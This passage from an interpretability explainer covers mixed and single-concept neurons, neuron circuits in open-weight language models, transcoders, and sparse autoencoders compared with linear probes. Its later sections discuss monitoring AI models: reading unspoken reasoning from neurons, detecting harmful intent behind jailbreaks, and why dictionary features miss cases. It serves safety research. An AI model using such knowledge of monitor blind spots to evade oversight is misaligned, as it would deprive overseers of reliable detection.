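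Overlap causes a similar problem for anyone studying the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference in a network's weights a central issue for explaining how a model works in general, not just on a single example.

### When training lines features up with neurons

In the toy model so far, rotating the narrow layer makes no difference, so nothing makes features line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues changed this by applying a ReLU to each neuron in that layer. For each level of feature rarity, they trained 1,000 networks with five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance, then examined the best network.

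| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons store |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | – |
| 20–50% | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 5–8% | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 features, each in a pair of neurons |

Common and important features get their own neurons, and the mixing spreads as features become rarer. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the network only has to copy its input and has no use for the extra ReLU. Unless the researchers prevent it, training adds a constant that keeps every neuron positive, which makes the ReLU irrelevant. Most features in language are much rarer than 4%, so from the table we would expect mostly polysemantic neurons in language models. The results of recordings from real models are more complicated.

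### The energy cost of mixing

Biological neurons have another reason to separate variables, because they can't fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this favours pure neurons. Suppose two independent variables, e₁ and e₂, each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries only e₁ has to add a constant of 1 to keep its activity non-negative. A neuron that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has to add 1.4, because e₁ can be −1 while e₂ is 1. If energy is the average squared activity, the constant adds 1.96 to the mixed neuron's energy use and 1 to the pure neuron's. The varying part of the activity uses the same amount of energy in both.

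Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks to be non-negative and to keep both activity and weights low. Individual neurons came to represent single variables, but removing any of these constraints led neurons to mix variables. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results, at least in the later layers. The mathematical support is narrower than the published paper claimed. The current version corrects one of the theorems, which holds only if the neurons' activity is a linear function of the variables and other conditions are met.

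*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) repeats the energy argument and adds that neurons differ, for example in their genetic type. These differences make neurons with similar responses more likely to cluster, which might explain some of the groups researchers have found in the rat orbitofrontal cortex.

Variables don't have to be independent for this argument to work. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that it matters more whether the variables reach their extremes together. Take a neuron that carries s₁ + s₂, where both variables range from −1 to 1 and are uncorrelated. If both can be −1 at once, the neuron needs an added constant of 2 to stay non-negative. The penalty is the square of the constant, so it is 4. Two pure neurons need constants of 1 each, for a total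 penalty of 2. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's penalty is only 1.44, which is lower than that of the two pure neurons.

In a linear network, removing a single data point from a corner switched the best code from pure to mixed. Dorrell and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks to report which of nine regions of an image contained a lit pixel, and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the data made the neurons mixed, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not.

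Taken literally, the theory fits the mouse recordings poorly. Mice sometimes turn the wheel the wrong way, so every combination of image side and choice occurs, and under the theory the most efficient code would represent them in separate neurons. Posani and colleagues instead found diverse mixtures in most regions. But the theory only covers how efficiently a code can represent variables faithfully, and a brain also has to combine them, which nonlinear mixing makes easier.

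The theorems also assume at least as many neurons as variables. They explain why a network with enough neurons might separate its variables, but they don't cover networks with more variables than neurons. Training for language models usually penalises large weights but not high activity, so the energy argument only partly applies to them.

### Holding several items at once

Jeffrey Bowers, who argued that the brain uses grandmother cells, proposed with colleagues in 2014 that selective neurons help a network hold several items in memory at once. Suppose four neurons represent "cat" as 1100, "dog" as 0011, "sun" as 1010 and "hat" as 0101. Each word is easy to recognise alone, but "cat" and "dog" together produce 1111, and so do "sun" and "hat". With one neuron per word, every pair would be distinct. Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which keeps information active over time,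 to hold several words at once. It learned units for single letters and words, and more of them when it had to hold more words.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since features that are often active at the same time get their own neurons. The room for sharing neurons depends on how many features are active compared with the number of dimensions. A few hundred active features in a layer with thousands of dimensions leave much more room than two words in four neurons.

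### Splitting neurons

A developer can also reduce sharing by changing the network's design. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) divided each neuron into several smaller ones without increasing the total number of non-zero weights. Each smaller neuron receives a different part of the original neuron's inputs.

In one test, the network received 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four and had to detect whether all four inputs in any group were true. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Doubling the number of neurons raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random. Random division helps because two groups interfere fully in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. If each of a neuron's inputs goes at random to one of two halves, the chance that all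 eight land in the same half is 1 in 128.

The best neurons in this test fire only when all four inputs in a group are true. They are localist for the group and nonlinearly mixed for the individual inputs, like the conjunction neuron c.

Splitting helped most when there were many features per neuron, although the gains levelled off beyond about 16 groups for eight neurons. Splitting also improved accuracy in image recognition, but there Kong and colleagues' method for keeping related inputs together did no better than splitting at random. They suggest the method probably didn't find the true features. They tested only fairly small networks, none of them a language model, and measured accuracy and overlap rather than how well a person could read a concept from one unit.

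*DUNE* (2026) describes a way to split a neuron after training without changing the network's behaviour. The method finds clusters that correspond to the neuron's concepts and creates a subunit for each. If an incoming weight clearly matters more for some concepts than for the rest, only the subunits for those concepts receive it. Otherwise, all the subunits get an equal share of the weight.

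## Neurons in open-weight language models: single concepts at high activation, mixtures below

In the toy networks, features as rare as most features in language always shared neurons, and early studies suggested that neurons in real language models were shared too. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated OpenAI project that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its loosest measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) cites both figures to show how far opinion has since moved. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks that most neurons in modern language models have one main job.

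Much of the newer evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download.

### Probes that can use only a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had already found more variety than those two figures suggest. They trained linear probes that could use at most k neurons in a layer. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best detects a feature. They tested more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

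In early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences, and the models represented a phrase such as "social security" with a combination of these neurons. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a general property of the text, such as being Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but as models grew, only some features gained a neuron of their own, while others split into finer features and many stayed the same or changed haphazardly.

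The errors of a one-neuron probe help show what the neuron responds to. If a probe for French has high recall but many false alarms, the neuron either also responds to unrelated things or represents something broader than French. If it has few false alarms but low recall, the neuron may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. The choice of test texts also matters. If researchers compare politicians' names only with random words, a neuron for people in general looks like a neuron for politicians. For reasons like these, Gurnee and colleagues considered it impossible to prove with the methods they had that a neuron stands for only one concept.

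### Two detectors in one neuron

The newer models in this section use gated neurons, which require a small change to the earlier description. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and its activation is σ(g) × u. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When the neuron is strongly active, its activation is therefore close to g × u, a product like the one that defines the conjunction neuron c. When u is negative, the activation can also be strongly negative.

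This product can be rewritten as

g × u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

With g positive, the activation is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. If the weights for g and u are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, g + u and g − u correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. One neuron thus contains two detectors, and recent studies treat each sign as a separate unit. A neuron with one concept for each sign looks polysemantic only to someone who ignores the sign. This can't explain the older results of Gurnee and colleagues, whose models had neurons without gates.

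### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of neurons, called a circuit, that accounts for a simple grammatical choice in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the scores the model gives the two verbs.

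They first estimated each neuron's contribution, or attribution, from 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The attribution is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect of a small change in that activation on the preference. If a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference, its attribution is 0.4. This estimate can be wrong because a neuron's effect changes with its activation. One remedy is to average the effect over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given sentence.

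They then took the neurons with the highest attributions and checked them by ablation on 40 new pairs. For this they set every other MLP neuron to its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (circuit only − all neurons averaged) / (full model − all neurons averaged)

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with all neurons averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 95%. The reverse test averages the circuit's neurons and leaves the rest unchanged. If much of the preference survives, the circuit leaves out other neurons that can produce it. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons had nearly perfect results on both tests.

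Earlier studies needed far larger circuits, partly because they measured after the down-projection, the step that adds up the neurons' fixed vectors, scaled by their activations. The sum is in the coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect these coordinates to line up with concepts. Circuits made of activations from before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those made of coordinates from after it. With RelP, the circuits made of activations were also about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

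The 200 neurons don't determine the verb by themselves, since attention keeps running during the test and the other neurons stay at their average activations. A small circuit also doesn't require single-concept neurons. For example, the adding pair, q₁ and q₂, is a perfect circuit for A, and both neurons are mixed.

### A reasoning step that the model doesn't write

Single neurons were more informative in a second experiment by Arora and colleagues, who asked the chat version of the same model for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to work out "Texas" without writing it. Attribution identified 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

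The researchers tested the groups by multiplying their activations by a chosen factor. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group never altered the model's top answer, but changing any of the other five did. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of the capital.

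This is encouraging for monitoring because an observer could find an unspoken intermediate step in a few neurons. But the labels describe the groups better than the individual neurons. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while a "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'". The researchers also knew which steps to expect when they chose 23 neurons out of 257.

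A neuron can be described by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds to the residual stream, and the two descriptions can differ. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the chat model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic for the subject of the text but localist for the word "John". The automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, an observer who knows only what a neuron adds may be unable to tell what the text is about. For example, a neuron that promotes the word "agent" could be active for both nerve agents and estate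 agents.

### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

Researchers thought neurons were too mixed to interpret, so many replaced them with learned units. A transcoder, for example, replaces one MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce nearly the same output, using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder, which is the input direction that activates it, and a decoder, which is the vector it adds to the output.

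In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of these learned features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random directions in a model with 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance.

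In 13 published transcoders for models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, neuron features usually accounted for about half of all feature activations or more at two thirds of the model's depth. The share was only 38% in one small Llama model. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, neuron features were almost absent from the early layers. The next table gives their share at two thirds depth in four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each transcoder in the table has about 262,000 features.

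| Model | Neurons in the layer | Share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The dictionary stays the same size while the number of neurons triples, so in the larger model there are more neurons to copy and less room for anything else. The matches therefore don't show that neurons become more localist as models grow. A match also doesn't show that the neuron stands for one concept. The layer's output is a sum of the neurons' contributions, so copying the neurons that contribute most is an obvious way to reproduce it. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so they covered only some of the contexts in which those neurons respond.

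The other features in the dictionary may not correspond to anything in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. Neuron features made up 78% of these recurring features in dictionaries of 32,000 features and 48% in dictionaries of a million. They also compared how the transcoder's output and the real layer's output respond to small changes in the input. The neuron features alone matched the real layer as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. However, a second training method produced many recurring features that were not neuron features, which the researchers haven't explained.

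### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how interpretable neurons and transcoder features are, using an automated test of how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate others. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the texts with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used texts sampled from the full range of activations.

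In Cammarata's essay, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. These resemble the concept cell for Oprah Winfrey that fired less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. From a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and another 2–4% are not yet understood, counting each sign of a neuron's activation separately. Cammarata says that these shares depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as one thing.

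It is hard to decide what counts as a single concept. Cammarata thinks neurons acquire extra responses by growing outwards from an original one, and describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but an observer who knows only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic. Knowing the history doesn't help a monitor much either. It is convenient if a neuron responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", but a neuron that has grown from explosives to fireworks displays will cause false alarms.

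Weak activations would matter less if the model hardly used them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activation range.

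Even the top 3% can be too broad for an alarm. If a concept appears in one in a thousand tokens, the top 3% contains at least 29 other tokens for every token with the concept. A threshold that isolates the concept would have to be much higher, and would miss any cases where the concept activates the neuron less strongly.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other parts of the model that cause them and use them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all the neuron's effect, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's activations from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. These are good results, but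 a description that lists two unrelated concepts could do equally well. Random text is also an easy comparison, since it rarely contains the near misses that cause false alarms.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the ablation on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The low figure from Tigges and colleagues left out an expert that is always active, and counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, and just grouping similar tokens had almost the same effect.

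The need for 286,000 neurons doesn't contradict the circuit of 200, since predicting ordinary text takes much more than choosing between two verbs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also needed far fewer, about 50 neurons per layer, but only after training an extra linear map to correct the layer's output. Their reduced models then matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did. None of these counts measures how many concepts a neuron represents, but they do mean that following everything a large model computes on a token requires examining many neurons, even if each is easy to interpret.

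### Phrases that have no neuron of their own

Neurons do worst on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for neurons and dictionary features that detect them. In the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the dictionary feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet readouts from neurons ranked a text with the phrase above a text without it 98.8% of the time on average.

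A neuron that responds to many phrases beginning with "social" could produce this pattern. It would separate "social security" from random text almost perfectly, even though some other phrase activates it more. An alarm built on that neuron would do very well in tests against random text, but in use it would also go off for other phrases beginning with "social".

The advantage of dictionaries varies widely, though. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the strongest example contained the target phrase for only 2.6% of phrases with one kind of transcoder and 21.7% with another, although the two ranked texts equally well. The figure for plain neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. This fits the toy model, in which a feature is more likely to get its own neuron when neurons are plentiful.

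Some ordinary concepts have no dedicated neuron either. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, rather than one dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do respond to red alone. An observer could identify the colour from all three neurons together, but not from any one of them.

### Groups of neurons that vote

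A concept can also have several neurons that largely duplicate one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying the groups' functions in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then divided the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons with a clustering algorithm.

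They then tested the communities on ten million new prompts. A community passed if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, and if the prediction survived when they removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the layers tested. They always kept a few neurons that are influential on most kinds of text. They measured changes with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the possible next tokens stay the same and grows as they diverge.

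Six neurons in six layers form one community, which makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four of the always-influential neurons, gave 0.053.

Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference. The most influential neuron could produce most of the effect alone, yet two others could replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, which resembles Konorski's idea of a redundant set of gnostic neurons. A neuron may therefore matter even if removing it alone has no effect. Redundancy isn't universal. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

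The communities explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction for 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. For 3.3% of prompts, a community explained twelve layers or more. The rest of the model's behaviour may be spread over more neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. An AI model sorted the communities by what they do:

| Kind of behaviour | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
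|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from having neurons dedicated to a function it must perform often and precisely, such as closing a bracket. They haven't tested this, and frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

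### Which code these models use

The code these models use falls between a purely localist one and a thoroughly mixed one. Its closest match in neuroscience is the sparse distributed code of the concept cells, except that many artificial neurons become fairly specific when strongly active.

| | Closer to one concept per neuron | Closer to a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Middle and late | Early |
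| Activation | Strongest | Weak and moderate |
| Kind of concept | Common functions, such as grammar and formatting, and some broad topics | Particular phrases, and facts that many neurons recall together |

The middle row has the strongest evidence, because several teams found the same pattern with different methods and models. The effect of depth is less clear. An early neuron isn't necessarily uninterpretable, since neurons that detect the plural "-s" or complete a word can form small groups in the very first layers. The third row fits the toy model's prediction that common and important features get their own neurons first. The prediction for the remaining features was too pessimistic, perhaps because the toy model's features were unrelated, whereas a real neuron can cover a family of related ones, such as places in Texas.

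A single neuron's activation can therefore be informative when it is very high, but is much less so when it is moderate. An inactive neuron is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, since other neurons may represent it. Reading several neurons together reduces both problems, as it did for the Aniston cells.

### The residual stream, attention and dangerous concepts

All of these studies concern MLP neurons, but a model's reasoning also happens elsewhere. Even if a model's neurons were perfectly localist, someone observing the residual stream would need a readout over many coordinates. Arora and colleagues did not test attention. Shilov and colleagues changed neurons only at the last token, so they would have missed a computation with steps at different points in the text, such as a plan that a model develops over several paragraphs.

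Most of the tested concepts are also harmless, such as verb forms, capitals, addition and line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied something closer to a model's internal state. They gave Gemma 3 27B impossible arithmetic puzzles, rejected its answers, and found neurons that respond to distress and apology. They used an AI model to filter the candidates, so the neurons fit their labels partly because they were selected to. They did not measure how often the same neurons respond to something else.

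Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how well neurons detect harmful text. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

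## Detecting harmful requests: one dictionary feature against a probe on the whole layer

A developer who wants to detect harmful requests more reliably than with hand-picked neurons has two main options. They can train a sparse autoencoder, which is meant to rewrite a layer's activations so that each concept has its own unit, and then watch the unit for harmful requests. Or they can use examples of harmful and harmless requests to train a linear probe on the whole layer. In direct comparisons since 2025, the probe has usually performed better.

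### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For each feature in its dictionary, the encoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where x is the layer's activation vector, eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and tries to rebuild x from the sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, plus a constant vector. If x̂ is the result, training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average of

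|x − x̂|² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, so most features end up at zero on any one token, and λ weights sparsity against accuracy. Templeton and colleagues include the length |dᵢ| in the penalty because the network could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ, which would avoid the penalty without making anything sparser. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

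Dictionary learning is meant to recover a localist code, in which each feature has its own unit, from a mixed one. For example, if one neuron encodes two features as h = f₁ − f₂, an autoencoder with the units ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) separates them, unless both are active at once. Researchers hope the same will work for millions of features in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, flattery and dangerous content, but they warn that a model may have a feature for lies because it knows about lies, even if it never tells any. Larger dictionaries also contained many features that never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million features never activated, leaving about 12 million working features.

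### Training a linear probe

Training an autoencoder requires no labels, whereas training a probe does. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training starts with arbitrary weights w and constant b and adjusts them after each labelled example. If y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probe's rating, the correction to w is proportional to (y − p)·x. Larger errors therefore produce larger corrections. For a harmful request, the correction is proportional to 0.1x if the probe rates it at 0.9, and to 0.8x if the probe rates it at 0.2. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorise the examples.

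A single dictionary feature is also a weighted sum of the whole layer with a threshold, as the formula for fᵢ shows. It is therefore a linear probe whose weights were learned by reconstructing activations instead of predicting labels. This isn't quite true of autoencoders that keep only the k most active features, because there a feature's activity also depends on the others. A trained probe could learn the same weights as the dictionary feature if they were the best ones. It should do worse than the feature only if its labeled examples are too few, mislabeled, or unlike the cases it is later used on.

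### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested those conditions on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the texts through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at the last token. For the dictionary method, they used published autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those. The competing methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, used the raw activations.

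They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To compare the methods, they imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data, and asked whether adding dictionaries to the choices improved the final result. They did this rather than count which method won each task because anyone who tries enough dictionaries will find one that happens to do well on the test set.

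With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would have picked a dictionary for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC would have fallen slightly. Dictionaries also gave no meaningful benefit with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. The researchers compared one dictionary method directly with logistic regression when up to half of the labels were flipped at random, and the dictionary was no better on average.

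They also tested eight tasks on data unlike the training set, where the dictionary method often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. Its automated description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this.

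Reading only the last token might have disadvantaged dictionaries, since the evidence for a property can be spread over a text. When the researchers instead took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, the dictionary method's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probe a comparable improvement by letting it learn how to weight the tokens. An earlier comparison from Anthropic was more favourable to dictionaries, but it used a weak baseline that took the maximum of each coordinate of the residual stream separately.

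### Harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real monitor. They wanted to detect whether a user intends harm, even when the request contains a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a character, and some harmless prompts looked harmful because they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used prompts from different sources, with two other jailbreaks and other ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

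A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely than thousands of raw activations to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Retraining the dictionaries partly on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

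The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries. Before the final tests, the researchers checked which dictionary features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and they found one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably helped the probe most.

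Even with an AUC of 0.999, a detector can make many errors when harmful requests are rare. On average, 0.1% of harmless requests score higher than a given harmful one. In a million requests, a reviewer working down from the highest score would read about 1,000 harmless requests, on average, before reaching that harmful one.

Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the dictionaries did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or it may be one that the dictionaries failed to learn. They reduced their work on sparse autoencoders partly because of this result and partly because of other teams' negative findings. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's wider move from trying to understand models completely to methods it can test on concrete safety tasks.

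### How a single feature misses cases

The training objective can produce a feature that stays inactive on some examples of its concept. Suppose that a layer represents "harmful request" by a direction g and "chemical weapon" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. An ordinary harmful request has the activation g, and a request for a chemical weapon has g + c. A dictionary with the directions g and c reproduces both activations perfectly. On the chemical weapon request, both features have activity 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

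A dictionary with the directions g and g + c also reproduces both perfectly. Only the second feature is active on the chemical request. The length of g + c is √2, so the penalty is about 1.4λ. Training therefore favors the second dictionary. Its "harmful request" feature is active on every ordinary harmful request but not on any request for a chemical weapon. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrower feature has absorbed part of the general one.

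If the dictionary has room for a merged feature for each kind of harm, these narrow features make the general feature redundant and replace it, which is known as splitting. If a concept splits evenly into five features, a monitor on one of them has a recall of 20%, even if it never raises a false alarm. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split a feature and still score well on the usual evaluations. Each narrow feature may be easy to describe, and together they reconstruct the activations accurately.

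Neither problem affects a linear probe in this example. With g as its weights, it scores 1 on both kinds of request. A developer could also add up all the relevant dictionary features, but would first have to find them and know that none was missing.

Newer designs reduce absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder has a small dictionary inside a larger one and must also reconstruct the activations with the small one alone. Narrow features found only in the larger dictionary therefore can't replace the general features in the small one. Smith and colleagues saw this as a promising sign.

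A feature can also be missing because the autoencoder leaves part of the activation unexplained (up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet). Some of what is lost matters for detecting harm. Smith and colleagues trained one probe on the original activations and another on an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Using the reconstruction lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar set, so a developer who checked only the familiar data would have missed most of the loss.

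Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw this in transcoders. A developer who retrains a monitor's dictionary may therefore not find the old feature again, and a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Dictionaries with near-random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from features they had chosen. They put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the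 features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features that the four types recovered were among the most common.

This is a problem for monitoring because the concepts a developer most wants to find may be rare in the text used to train the dictionary. Unlike real concepts, the artificial features had unrelated directions and occurred independently of one another, so the exact percentages may not apply to real models. Dictionaries trained on real models probably still favor common features, because training favors features that reduce the total error, and a rare feature reduces it on few examples.

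Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real language models while restricting what the dictionaries could learn. In one control, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In a milder control, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The next table compares the milder control with full training.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
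|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

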